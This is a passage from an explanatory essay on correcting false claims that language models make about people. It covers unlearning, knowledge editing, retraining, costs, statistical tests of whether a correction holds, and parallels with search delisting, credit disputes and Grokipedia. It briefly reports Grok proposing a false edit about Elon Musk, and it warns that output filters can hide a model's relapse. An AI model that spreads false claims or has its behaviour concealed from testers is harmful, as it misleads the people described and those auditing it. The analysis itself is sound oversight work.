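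Forgetting several people is harder still. In the 2024 experiments, gradient ascent destroyed the model when it had to forget 30 people at once, while NPO and DPO failed to forget without losing other facts. Refusal training remained stable with 50 people. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) is closer to a provider's situation because the requests arrive in sequence, in five groups of four people. Plain gradient ascent collapsed at the fourth group. The paper's proposed method restricts each change to directions that should not affect other knowledge. It made the decline smoother and kept usefulness nearly constant when combined with some other objectives. Even so, the test covered only 20 people, and a large provider could receive thousands of requests.

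### What fills the gap

*TOFU* judges an unlearned model by how closely it resembles one that never learned the fact. Xu, Qu and colleagues approximate this ignorance with a model's answers about invented facts. But a model that never learned a fact, such as someone's birthday, often guesses, so perfect unlearning can replace a learned error with a guessed one.

Suppose that when someone asks about Brekke's licence, the model answers "suspended" with a probability of 80%, "valid" 10%, "revoked" 6% and "expired" 4%. If unlearning removes "suspended" and the others keep their proportions, "valid" rises to 50%, "revoked" to 30% and "expired" to 20%. Half the answers are still false, and the most common false answer is now "revoked", which is worse than "suspended".

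Jin and colleagues found that gradient ascent, DPO and NPO tended to leave the model with a different wrong answer, while refusal training and instructions usually led it to decline. In *Confess What You Know* (2026), several unlearned models answered a question about a fictional author. Some repeated the fact they should have forgotten, one invented a different attribute, and one expressed uncertainty. According to *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), strong unlearning harms the model in general, while mild unlearning leaves it fluent enough to make up something new in place of the forgotten fact.

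Unlearning alone can at best leave a model uncertain. That might suit Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who wants privacy, but not Brekke or Brian Hood, who need the model to give the true answer instead of the false one.

Unlearning may also be too blunt to remove a single claim. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) varied the share of correct statements in the forget set from 0 to 100% and found that gradient ascent made the model forget the celebrities in *RWKU* about equally well each time. This helps providers, who don't need a perfect list of what the model has learned. But the test measures how much true information the model loses. If training on false statements about a person erases true ones just as well, the method seems to weaken the model's information about that person as a whole. An attempt to remove the claim that Hood is a convict could also remove information about his employer and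 his part in reporting the bribes.

A correction request can avoid the gap because it usually includes the right answer. In DPO, the developer chooses which answer the model should prefer. Jin and colleagues used invented descriptions as the preferred answers, which explains why general knowledge fell so sharply in their test. A provider could instead prefer "valid" and reject "suspended". This would make the false claim less likely and the true one more likely in the same training run, although the training would still need varied questions to have much effect on the farmer's list. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) similarly notes that missing knowledge may call for correction rather than removal.

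### Correcting the data for the next model

Changing the training data before training the next model avoids most of these side effects. The model learns about Brekke the same way it learns everything else, and nobody has to alter a finished model. This also prevents the error instead of hiding it with later training that further changes to the model can undo.

Finding every source is difficult. Jin and colleagues note that a model's memory of one fact may come from many places in the training data, and compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack. Even if Brekke reports the newspaper article, other sites may have copied it, summarised it or discussed it in a forum. If there are 20 such pages and a search has a 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is 36%.

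Deleting false sources is also less effective than replacing them. Suppose the developer finds 15 of the 20 false pages, and one other page contains the newspaper's correction. If it deletes the 15, the next model is trained on five false pages and one true one. If it replaces them with accurate documents, the model is trained on five false pages and 16 true ones. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier research in which models favoured the more frequent claim when claims conflicted, so the second mixture is more likely to produce a correct answer. Their experiment with notices suggests that keeping the false articles and adding a warning label would be the least effective option.

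The synthetic documents about Brekke could also go into the new training data. Nutter and colleagues treat this as the proper way to use the technique. They developed grafting only because changes to the initial training data are expensive to test, since a developer has to repeat all the later stages to see the effect of each change.

A person may have to wait a long time for the next model. If a developer trains a new base model once a year and releases it nine months after finalizing the training data, someone who writes just before the data are final waits nine months, and someone who writes just after waits 21. The average wait is 15 months, far beyond the GDPR's usual one-month limit. A new version may also rely on the same data, since developers can release several products based on one base model. In the meantime, Brekke would need an output filter, a web search or further training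 to protect her.

### The cost of one correction and of ten thousand

Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to have one model write 20 million tokens of documents for a single claim, and $16 with a cheaper model. They don't give the cost of training, but one can estimate it from the standard rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token.

The estimate below assumes a model with 70 billion parameters, 10,000 documents of 500 tokens each per correction at the higher price, and an equal amount of ordinary web text. It also assumes a processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, $50 of employee time per request, and $1 million to test and release a changed model. The $1 million figure is a guess, and it affects the estimate most.

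| | One correction | Batch of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the evidence | $50 | $500,000 |
| Writing documents | $20 | $200,000 |
| Training | $9 | $87,500 |
| Testing and release | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total per correction | about $1,000,000 | about $179 |

Each new fact needs its own documents, so writing and training cost the same per correction in both columns. Batching saves money by dividing the cost of testing and release among more people. A larger commercial model would cost more to train, but even ten times the training cost would add only about $80 to each correction in the batch.

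If a developer trained a new model from scratch to make 10,000 corrections, the energy would cost a few hundred dollars per correction, not counting processors or staff. If the developer were training a new model anyway, the only added cost would be finding and changing the relevant documents.

The price is more certain than whether 10,000 corrections can fit into one model without interfering with each other. The closest experiment is in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 invented facts, with 200 to 500 documents for each. The model's scores on three tests of general ability didn't measurably change, and it remained better at distinguishing real names from invented ones than models trained on a single fact. At 350 documents per fact, writing the documents and training on them would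 cost about $1 per correction under the assumptions above.

Sutradhar and Roger put each fact in the prompt during training to teach the model to accept whatever fact a researcher placed there later. A correction, however, has to work when the prompt contains only the customer's question. Their result shows that a model can be trained on text about 10,000 facts in one run without obvious damage, but not that it would remember all of them when they aren't in the prompt.

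Batches also take time to fill. If a tenth of the requests OpenAI received in 2024 concerned false answers, the company would need almost 16 months to collect 10,000 of them. Monthly batches would contain about 640 corrections, and each correction would cost around $1,650, mostly for testing and release. A provider that updates its model every month for other reasons would have to test it anyway, so each correction would add about $79, of which $50 pays the person who reads the evidence.

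## Testing whether a correction took hold

Somebody has to notice the error, and then somebody has to test whichever repair the provider chooses. Brekke can search the web for her own name, but a chatbot's answer about her depends on the question asked.

### Finding out what a model links to a name

Staufer measures how strongly a model links a person h to a value v, such as "suspended". The measure starts from the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is −ln of the probability that the model gives the value in a sentence about the person. With the constants that Staufer chose, the score simplifies to

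score(h, v) = average of NLL(h′, v) − NLL(h, v),

where h′ stands for scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". Suppose a model gives "suspended" a probability of 20% after Brekke's name and 2% after each scrambled version. The score is then ln(0.20/0.02), or about 2.3. If the probability is 20% in both cases, the score is zero, because the model would produce the word about anybody with a similar name.

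A value counts as learned if it scores higher than 100 alternatives, but the result depends heavily on how one counts results across different phrasings. Under a strict count, which required the same result across phrasings, Llama 3.1 8B had learned 38.8% of the tested facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about lesser-known people. Under a lenient count, which required only one successful phrasing, the figure for well-known people rose above 80% for every type of fact. The strict count is closer to the definition of a model belief, but the lenient count matters more to Brekke, who can lose a customer over a single unlucky wording. Staufer suggests that the lenient count may also be enough for the GDPR.

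Chatbots such as ChatGPT don't reveal the probabilities that this method needs. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) adapts the method into LMP2, a browser tool for testing one's own name. The user enters a name and the true value of a feature, such as a place of residence. LMP2 shortens the true value to its first two letters, adds 20 random two-letter beginnings, and puts each of them at the end of up to five differently worded sentences. The model completes the last word of each sentence. LMP2 then reports the most common answers and how far they converged on one value. Testing one feature on a single model takes up to 105 questions, so testing all 50 features takes up to 5,250.

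In tests of eight models, this confidence score clearly separated 100 famous people from 100 invented names. For 303 ordinary EU residents, GPT-4o was right at least 60% of the time on 11 of the 50 features. It was right about sex for 94% of participants and about eye colour for 74%.

Such figures don't show that the model had read about these people, because it could have guessed some traits from their names. A Scandinavian name, for example, makes blue eyes a reasonable guess. In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues, 2026), participants who thought their name revealed their background got more accurate results than the others (50.3% against 28.4%). The researchers argue that high accuracy on less common traits such as blue eyes can't come only from guessing the majority answer, but they conclude that a model's output can establish an association, not where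 it came from.

Since the model has to complete a word, it can't easily reply that it doesn't know. For invented people, most models confidently produced defaults, such as "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number. Brekke should therefore run the same questions with a made-up name for comparison. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), which tests how models judge people when a text lacks the relevant evidence, screened its control names against Wikidata. That screening removes famous people but not private people with the same name.

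LMP2 covers only features that fit into one to three words. A wrong birthday fits, and a conviction can, but the stories about Starbuck's accusers would not. People also avoided testing some of the features that worried them most. Survey participants were most concerned about phone numbers, medical conditions and home addresses, yet fewer than 3% of those who used the tool chose to test phone numbers or medical conditions.

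### What PersonQA measures

Providers mostly measure errors about people in general. OpenAI reports how often a model answers correctly and how often it makes something up (the hallucination rate) on PersonQA, its set of questions about people. In 2025 the hallucination rate was 16% for o1, 33% for its successor o3 and 48% for the smaller o4-mini, according to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*. The trend later reversed. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that GPT-5-Thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 in newer tests.

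Judging models by accuracy alone can favor one that makes more false statements. Kalai and colleagues compare two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered slightly fewer correctly (22%) but only 26% incorrectly, because it declined to answer the rest.

A provider can use PersonQA to detect when a new model guesses more about people than the last one did, but Brekke's correction needs a separate test.

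### A test in six steps

Brekke, or somebody testing on her behalf, could proceed as follows.

1. Repeat the original question many times, each time in a new chat, both before and after the correction. The first round shows how often the false claim appears and whether it stays the same, as a learned error would. If the claim appeared in only 1% of answers to begin with, a clean second round proves little.
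2. Reword and translate the question. Unfinished sentences belong in the test too, because models trained to refuse questions about a celebrity could still complete sentences about that person. Brekke needs Norwegian as well as English, while LMP2 works only in English.
3. Ask questions that depend on the fact, such as which vets in Bergen may prescribe antibiotics. One list without Brekke means nothing. If the model names five of 40 equally suitable vets at random, it leaves her out 87.5% of the time. But if the false belief had reduced her share of lists to 2%, a successful correction would raise the number of times she appears in 300 lists from about 6 to about 38.
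4. Ask about namesakes, such as another Hanne Brekke who really did lose a licence. The tester has to add details to distinguish the two women, and this changes the test. Staufer found that true background facts in the prompt made every tested model less likely to recall the fact in question. Brekke should therefore use her name both with and without "the vet in Bergen".
5. Switch off web search and user memory, which is what the app has stored from earlier chats. If Brekke once told ChatGPT that her licence is valid, it may repeat this to her and nobody else. Staufer and Morehouse point out that memory settings have no effect on what the model learned in training. She should then switch search back on, because her customers will use it, and test on several days. Google's false claims about the Munich publishers recurred over three weeks.
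6. Repeat everything after each model update.

It can be hard to tell which version of a model a test result refers to. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, describes GPT-5.6 as a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. On 6 August the company gave ChatGPT's users new versions but kept the July versions of Sol and Luna in its coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). Four weeks after the release, a test in which "GPT-5.6 Sol" no longer repeated the error could therefore refer to either of two models. Staufer and colleagues recommend recording the prompts, the model and its version, the times and the number of questions.

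The tester also has to judge answers by their meaning. A search for the word "suspended" would flag "Reports that Brekke was suspended are wrong", which is a correct answer, and miss "Brekke was barred from practising in 2016", which repeats the false claim. The German courts' core theory, under which two statements count as the same if their core is the same, would be a sensible rule.

### How much 300 clean answers prove

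Suppose that the false claim appears in a share p of answers and that the answers are independent of one another. The chance of n clean answers in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

So if all n answers are clean, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 1% for 300 answers. The table applies this limit to Brekke, assuming people ask about her 300 times a year, and to Starbuck, assuming a million questions a year.

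| Clean answers in the test | Highest plausible error rate | False answers a year about Brekke | False answers a year about Starbuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | up to 29 | up to 95,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | up to 3 | up to 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | fewer than 1 | up to 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | fewer than 1 | up to 100 |

These are upper limits, and the real numbers may be zero. One false answer among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. At a minute per question, 300 trials would take Brekke five hours and 30,000 would take her 500 hours, so only software can do the larger tests.

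The rule fails if the answers aren't independent. Suppose a tester uses 30 wordings ten times each, and the wording alone determines whether the false claim appears. The 300 answers then count as only 30 independent trials, and up to about 10% of wordings could still trigger the claim. Using 300 different wordings once each gives a better estimate of the overall rate.

Repeating a failed test until it passes invalidates the result. If the true error rate is 1%, a test of 300 answers has a 5% chance of showing no errors. A provider that repeats the test ten times has a 40% chance of passing at least once without having changed anything. It should report every test, including the failures.

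Even a careful test covers only the kinds of conversation the tester sampled. A customer who has already heard about the supposed suspension may ask in a way Brekke wouldn't think of.

### When earlier text brings back the old answer

Most tests of knowledge editing put the question to the model without any preceding conversation. In *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when other text comes first. In one example, they edited a model to say that Tim Cook works for Amazon. When a question about who develops the iPhone came before the test sentence, the model again said that he works for Apple.

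The researchers used Wikidata to find words connected with each fact and had a language model write 314,385 short sentences containing those words. They then made 1,000 edits with each of several methods. They counted an edit as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens contained the new answer but not the old one. The table gives success rates for Llama 3 8B. CoRE, their own method, adds varied preceding text during editing and penalises differences between the internal vectors the model produces with each text.

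| Text before the test sentence | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| A sentence naming the subject | 86.4% | 89.0% |
| A sentence with a word related to the old answer | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| A sentence containing the old answer | 46.4% | 55.4% |

Brekke should worry most about the last row. A customer who writes "I heard she was suspended. Can she still treat my dog?" has put the old answer before the question. The scoring exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a model that explicitly rejected the old answer would also fail. But related words also caused a considerable drop, and a related word alone caused about as large a drop as a full sentence.

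MEMIT's corrections also held less often when the earlier text came from a user. In a separate test with a shorter output, MEMIT succeeded in 86.5% of cases when a sentence related to the old answer came before the test sentence as plain text, and in 73.9% when the same sentence came from the user in a chat. Park and colleagues suspect that training to please users makes models pay more attention to what users write.

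EMMET, a relative of MEMIT, did best, succeeding in 78% of cases even when the old answer came first. But the edited model's average score on general ability tests fell from 49.9 to 7.4, so a provider could not release it. The unedited model passed 40% of the tests when the preceding sentence contained the new answer, presumably because it copied the word. A tester who mentions in the prompt that Brekke's licence is valid can therefore get the right answer from a model that hasn't changed.

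These edits replaced well-known truths with falsehoods, so a true correction about an obscure vet may hold up better.

### The old fact under the edit

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, offer an explanation for such relapses. They edited three models with ROME and MEMIT, and the edited models almost always ranked the new answer above the old one. For each model and method, they then used 3,000 edits to train a single mask, which sets a small share of the weights in one edited layer to zero. They tested the mask on edits of other facts.

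On the unseen edits, the mask made the models rank the original answer above the new one again in 68 to 82% of cases, although it removed only 4.5 to 15.3% of the layer's weights. Choosing at random between the two answers would score 50%, so stronger evidence comes from the masked models' first choice among all possible next words, which matched the choice before editing in 60 to 78% of cases. The mask could not have supplied these answers, because the researchers had trained it on different facts.

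Holmov and colleagues conclude that both methods suppress a fact without overwriting it. The edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and attention modules in later layers respond so strongly that they no longer retrieve the original fact, which other parts of the model still contain. When the researchers applied the mask during editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests that the edits depend on this mechanism. The mechanism would also explain why an edit to Brian Hood's role rarely affects questions that don't mention his name.

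No customer will ever apply such a mask, but something else, such as a later update, could weaken the signal and bring back the claim that Hood was a convict.

### Facts that return after unlearning

Unlearning has a similar weakness, because the model may keep much of the information that produced the unwanted answer. Staufer notes that researchers have often recovered supposedly unlearned information by training the model a little further or by using adversarial prompts. Further training is routine when a provider updates a model or another company adapts it to its own documents, so either could restore the claim about Brekke by accident.

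Companies often round a model's weights to save memory, and this can also undo a correction. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, and the company then rounds all weights to the nearest tenth. Both values round to 0.5, so this part of the correction is lost. Methods that make only tiny changes, to protect other facts, are the most vulnerable. The original belief, however, can survive rounding well. Staufer found that in models that had not undergone unlearning, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 hardly affected recall of facts, though recall fell sharply at 2 bits.

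A provider should test the compressed version of the model that customers will use. It can also train a spare copy briefly on unrelated text and repeat the test questions. A correction that disappears after this brief training is unlikely to last through the next few updates.

### What probes add

Questions alone can't distinguish a model that has lost a false belief from one that just doesn't express it. A probe of the model's internal vectors may be able to tell them apart. Park and colleagues used a related technique called the logit lens, which converts the vectors in each layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. In the example about Tim Cook, "Apple" gradually emerged in the later layers. If a provider saw "suspended" emerge in this way and end up only slightly less likely than "valid", it would know that the correction was fragile, even if none of the 300 answers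 repeated the false claim.

But the presence of information doesn't prove that the model uses it. A well-informed model might represent both that Brekke's licence is valid and that a newspaper once reported it suspended. It needs the second fact to answer a customer who asks about the article. A probe that looks for a link between Brekke and a suspension would flag this model, even though it is the kind of model she wants.

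A probe's results also depend on its training examples. In *Believe It or Not*, ordinary probes classified most implanted falsehoods as true, while specially trained ones detected most of them. A probe may have learned to recognise whether a statement sounds typical, which often correlates with truth but is not the same thing.

False alarms become a serious problem in large batches. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 corrections left the old belief in place, and that a probe detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the successful ones. The probe will flag 450 failures and 950 successes, so about two out of three alarms will be false. A provider could still use the probe to decide which corrections to test with more questions, but shouldn't accept or reject a correction on the probe's result alone.

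### Who can check what

| Test | Complainant | Provider | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions in the public product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask with the filters switched off | Only if an unfiltered API exists | Yes | If it gets access from the provider |
| Read weights and internal vectors | Only if the weights are public | Yes | If it gets access from the provider |
| See what happened to other people's requests | No | Yes | If it demands the records |

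The difference between the first two rows matters when there is an output filter. If a filter removes every sentence that links Brekke to a suspension, 300 clean answers are good evidence about what ChatGPT's users see, but no evidence about the model. The filter can also hide a relapse. If an update doubles how often the model produces the claim, Brekke won't notice until somebody removes the filter or the claim appears in wording the filter doesn't match.

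An outsider can sometimes detect a filter by comparing the chatbot with the API, as users did with OpenAI's blocked names. If the API makes the false claim and the chatbot doesn't, a filter is a likely explanation, but the two may run different versions of the model. Questions that depend on the fact without stating it help because they give a filter for names and details nothing to match.

The provider can run every test, but it has an interest in the result. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that in an internal evaluation, GPT-3.5 had blocked private or sensitive information 98% of the time and GPT-4 100% of the time, but it offered nothing to corroborate this. The regulators tested ChatGPT themselves as ordinary users. They recommended that OpenAI measure how accurate ChatGPT's statements about people are, or have a qualified third party do it. That would give an average for everyone,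 but it would not show whether granted requests had worked.

A regulator could test a provider's corrections with the same statistics that apply to answers. It would pick 60 granted requests at random and have the provider run the full set of questions for each, once with filters on and once with them off. The regulator should choose the wordings and keep them secret until the test, so that the provider can't train the model on them. If all 60 corrections passed, the regulator could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of granted requests had failed. With 300 questions per person for each filter setting, the test would require 36,000 answers.

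Complainants could also pool their results. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines groups of auditors who can only question a model and who combine their statistics. The usual protection against a dishonest participant is to discard results far from the majority, but this also removes honest auditors who test unusual groups. With correction requests, the unusual results matter most. If 97 out of 100 people report clean answers and three still see the false claim half the time, such a rule would discard those three reports. It would be better to ask the three for their saved conversations and repeat their questions.

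## Individual corrections at scale: search delisting, credit reports and Grokipedia

OpenAI doesn't publish how many false statements about people it has corrected, but other systems provide some evidence of what happens when individual requests come in large numbers. Since 2014, Google has judged Europeans' requests to hide search results. American credit agencies have had to investigate disputes about their files for decades. On Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model Grok, readers suggest corrections and Grok decides whether to accept them.

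### Half a million people with something to hide or fix

In 2010 Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, complained that a Google search for his name led to two newspaper notices from 1998. They announced the auction of his property to recover social security debts, a matter settled years earlier. In May 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in his favour in the Google Spain case. Under the ruling, described in Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, people can ask a search engine to remove links from the results for their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, out of date or excessive. The linked page stays online, and other search terms can still lead to it.

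The notices about Costeja were accurate, so delisting applies to old but accurate information as well as to falsehoods. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* points out that the search engine itself has to decide whether a person's privacy outweighs the public's right to find the page.

*Insights about the first three years of the right to be forgotten* reports that Google received requests from about 502,000 people and organisations in the first five years. The requests covered 3.2 million links, or about 1,750 a day, and 45% of the links met the conditions for removal. A large company can evidently judge individual cases in bulk for years. But Google only has to decide whether to hide a link, not write a correct version of the page, and if it refuses, the person can still go to a data protection authority or a court.

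Many requests fail for simple reasons. *Remember the Right to Be Forgotten?*, by the law firm Manatt, lists insufficient information (24.7%) and pages that did not include the person's name (23.2%) among Google's grounds for refusal. Professionals probably make fewer such mistakes. Search Engine Land reports that the 1,000 most frequent requesters, mostly law firms and reputation management agencies, made 14.6% of requests and obtained 20.8% of delistings. They got about one and a half times as many links removed per request as everyone else. They may have had better cases or listed more links each time, but people who can pay for help use the system more.

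Some requesters want to hide facts that the public has good reason to know. Search Engine Watch's *Right to Be Forgotten* reprints an example from 2014 in which a Swiss financial professional asked Google to remove more than ten links to reports of his arrest and conviction for financial crimes. Google refused. Attempts that succeed by deceiving Google are harder to count, because they appear in its statistics as ordinary delistings.

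### Disputing a credit report

Equifax, Experian and TransUnion keep files on most American adults, with entries on loans and payments that lenders supply. Employers and landlords use these files too, so a false entry can cost someone a job or a flat. The Fair Credit Reporting Act sets out what happens when a person disputes an entry:

1. The agency passes the dispute to the lender within five business days.
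2. It investigates, normally within 30 days, or 45 if the person sends more information during that time.
3. If the entry is wrong, incomplete or impossible to verify, the agency corrects or deletes it.
4. A deleted entry may return only if the lender certifies that it is complete and accurate. The agency must then notify the person within five business days.

Credit reporting agencies must also have procedures to prevent deleted entries from reappearing. A similar rule for chatbots would make providers test each new model on corrections they had already accepted. If the new model again generated the claim that Hanne Brekke, the fictional vet, had lost her licence, the provider would have to tell her.

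In a 2012 study of errors in credit files, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 1,001 volunteers review their reports from all three agencies with the help of a study associate. Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports* says that 26% found at least one error that might affect their credit score, and 5% had errors that could get them worse terms on loans or insurance. One in five participants had an agency correct an error after a dispute. So about three quarters of those who found a possible error got at least one correction, though people without an associate might do worse. The FTC later contacted 121 participants with unresolved disputes, and nearly 70% still believed their reports were wrong.

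People who are unhappy with the result can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that forwards complaints to companies and collects the replies. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 352,400 complaints of all kinds in 2019, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. Of the 2025 complaints, 5.8 million concerned credit or other consumer reports. One person can file several complaints, because each company involved gets its own.

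In 2025 companies reported relief other than money, such as a corrected entry, in 40% of credit reporting complaints, or about 2.1 million cases. They closed 51% with only an explanation. The 2.1 million cases far exceed the 75,560 requests OpenAI granted in 2024, but correcting a credit file is easier because it has separate fields that a clerk can change without affecting anyone else's file.

In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of the people complaining said they had already disputed the entry with the credit agency. From 2024 to mid-2025, Experian confirmed this about as often as people reported it, but Equifax did so in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%. The agencies probably recorded disputes differently, since people had little reason to misreport them more often for two agencies than for the third. By mid-2025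 all three took more than 50 days on average to answer complaints, close to the limit of 60, and they sent some replies, nearly unchanged, to more than 1,000 people each.

### A language model as the judge

Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025 with roughly 885,000 articles and now has more than six million. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) explains that readers can't edit the articles directly. They can highlight a passage and use a form to suggest a change, which Grok approves or rejects. A public log shows the outcome.

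*Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) draws on 225,496 suggested edits to 34,519 Grokipedia pages. Grok approved 76.5% of factual corrections before late April 2026, and the median decision took about three minutes in the early months. An earlier analysis in Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) put the approval rate for human suggestions at 70%. By then Grok was making more than three quarters of the suggestions itself, and it rejected a third of its own.

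These rates don't measure accuracy, because Grok could approve bad suggestions and reject good ones. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him, which was labeled as fact-checked by Grok (*Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, 2026). A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name and gave him 19 years in the minor leagues. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had no errors, but Adair credited Grokipedia with finding details that Wikipedia lacks.

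*What did Elon change?* (2025) found that much of Grokipedia's content derives from Wikipedia, but that Grokipedia cites many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable. According to figures DiResta quotes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, 85.3% of Grokipedia's pages on controversial topics cite at least one such source, compared with 53% of Wikipedia's.

Accepted corrections can also get lost. On 14 March 2026 Grokipedia seems to have rewritten its articles in bulk. Its log identified each suggestion by the passage the reader had highlighted, and many of those passages could not be found after the rewrite. The log then relabelled accepted suggestions as rejected. Nine of ten early corrections to the article on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them. A correction lasts longer if the provider records the claim itself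 rather than its location in a text, and a language model's beliefs have no such location.

Decisions on suggested edits to Grokipedia stopped around 24 April. DiResta and Robertson suggested adding the undisputed fact that SpaceX had gone public in June, but got no response. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. xAI had not announced the halt, and no law set a deadline for its decisions. Editing resumed in late September, so a person with a false biography could have waited five months for a decision that used to take minutes.

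### Who complains and who never finds out

Adair knew without research that he is 5 feet 8 inches tall and never managed the Chicago White Sox. Only seven of the 32 errors about him were details Grok seemed to have made up. An outside fact-checker would have had to trace the other 25 through Grok's sources one by one.

But most people don't read everything that a system produces about them. Credit law partly solves this problem. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the FTC explained that a company that refuses someone credit or a job because of a credit report must notify the person, so people hear about a report when it has counted against them. The notice also says that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors.

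Nobody notifies Brekke when a farmer reads a false answer about her and calls another vet. The farmer has no duty to tell her, and the chatbot's provider couldn't tell her without revealing a private conversation. The free credit report would be easier to copy. Once a year, a provider could ask its model a standard set of questions about anybody who proves their identity, and send them the answers. If a million people signed up and the provider asked 100 questions about each, the model would have to produce 100 million answers, which is less than a quarter of the number of people who used Google's chatbot each month in 2025. This would find errors that people don't suspect, much as the FTC's volunteers found errors once somebody went through their credit reports with them. It would miss false claims that appear only in unusual conversations.

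A small number of users also submit a large share of the corrections. Thirteen people made 42.6% of all human suggestions on Grokipedia, nearly 40,000 in total, while more than half of contributors made only one. The most active person suggested over 8,000 corrections to 4,000 pages. The pattern at Google is similar, except that the heaviest users of delisting mostly work for paying clients, while the Grokipedia contributors appear to be volunteers. Large totals therefore don't mean that a system serves everyone equally. A vet with a busy practice will probably file one request at most.

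### Who decides what is true

Google decides delisting requests itself, although it has no special knowledge of the people involved. This would matter more if somebody claimed that the page was false, but the usual question is whether a fact is still relevant, and Google can read the page to assess that.

Credit agencies mostly rely on the lender to check disputed entries. The lender has the records but may also have made the mistake. In complaints to the CFPB, people said agencies had accepted the lender's word without a thorough review. A newspaper that published a false story about Brekke would be in the same position as the lender if OpenAI asked it whether the story was true.

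Grok is in a worse position to judge a correction if it has learned the error itself, because the false belief that led it to write a sentence could also lead it to reject the correction. On 31 January 2026, Grok itself suggested a false addition to Elon Musk's article, saying that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned him, one day after the US government released files that did. A provider could reduce this problem by having a different model judge each request from documents alone, not from what it remembers about the person.

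The best judge of Brekke's case is the authority that issued her licence. It keeps the official record, and it neither wrote the false story nor benefits from a favourable answer. Similar records exist for court judgments and company registrations, so software could settle many requests by looking them up. Most private matters have no such record, including the accusations Robby Starbuck is suing Google over.

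### How false requests get in

Sensible rules can still give people a reason to abuse a correction system. Credit agencies have to delete an entry they can't verify in time, which protects people from debts nobody can prove but also rewards people who dispute true debts. Suppose a lender fails to answer one dispute in ten. Somebody who disputes a real debt three times then has a 27% chance of getting it deleted, at least until the lender certifies it again. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* quotes the CFPB on businesses that try to raise people's credit scores by disputing accurate information.

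AI makes it easier to file complaints in bulk. The CFPB blames language models and AI agents for helping bad actors flood its system with duplicate and spurious complaints, but doesn't estimate how many complaints AI wrote. According to Mondaq, the agencies' software rejects batches of complaints that share phrases and sentences. That defence is already weakening because a chatbot can word each complaint differently.

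It is hard to know how many of the complaints are dishonest. In 2025, companies returned about 470,000 complaints to the CFPB because they suspected fraud, and a single credit agency made more than 90% of those returns. If the three agencies received similar numbers of complaints, that agency suspected fraud in about a quarter of its cases, while all other companies together did so in about 1%. Either dishonest people strongly preferred that agency, or it was much quicker to call a complaint fraudulent.

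Even careful reviewers introduce many errors if dishonest requests greatly outnumber honest ones. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 honest requests and 1,000 dishonest ones, and accepts 90% of the honest ones and 10% of the dishonest ones. It makes 9,000 real corrections and introduces 100 new errors. If AI tools raise the number of dishonest requests to 50,000, the same reviewers introduce 5,000 new errors, and more than a third of their changes are wrong.

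The CFPB responded by making complaints harder to file. In February 2026 it told people to dispute an entry with the credit agency and wait up to 45 days for the result before complaining, according to the Native American Financial Services Association's *CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes* (2026). In June it announced that new online accounts would need a verified email address and mobile number, and that third parties would have to disclose their role, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026) reports that the CFPB developed the changes with the three credit agencies and other companies. The CFPB is also considering letting agencies return a complaint unanswered if the person hasn't disputed the entry first.

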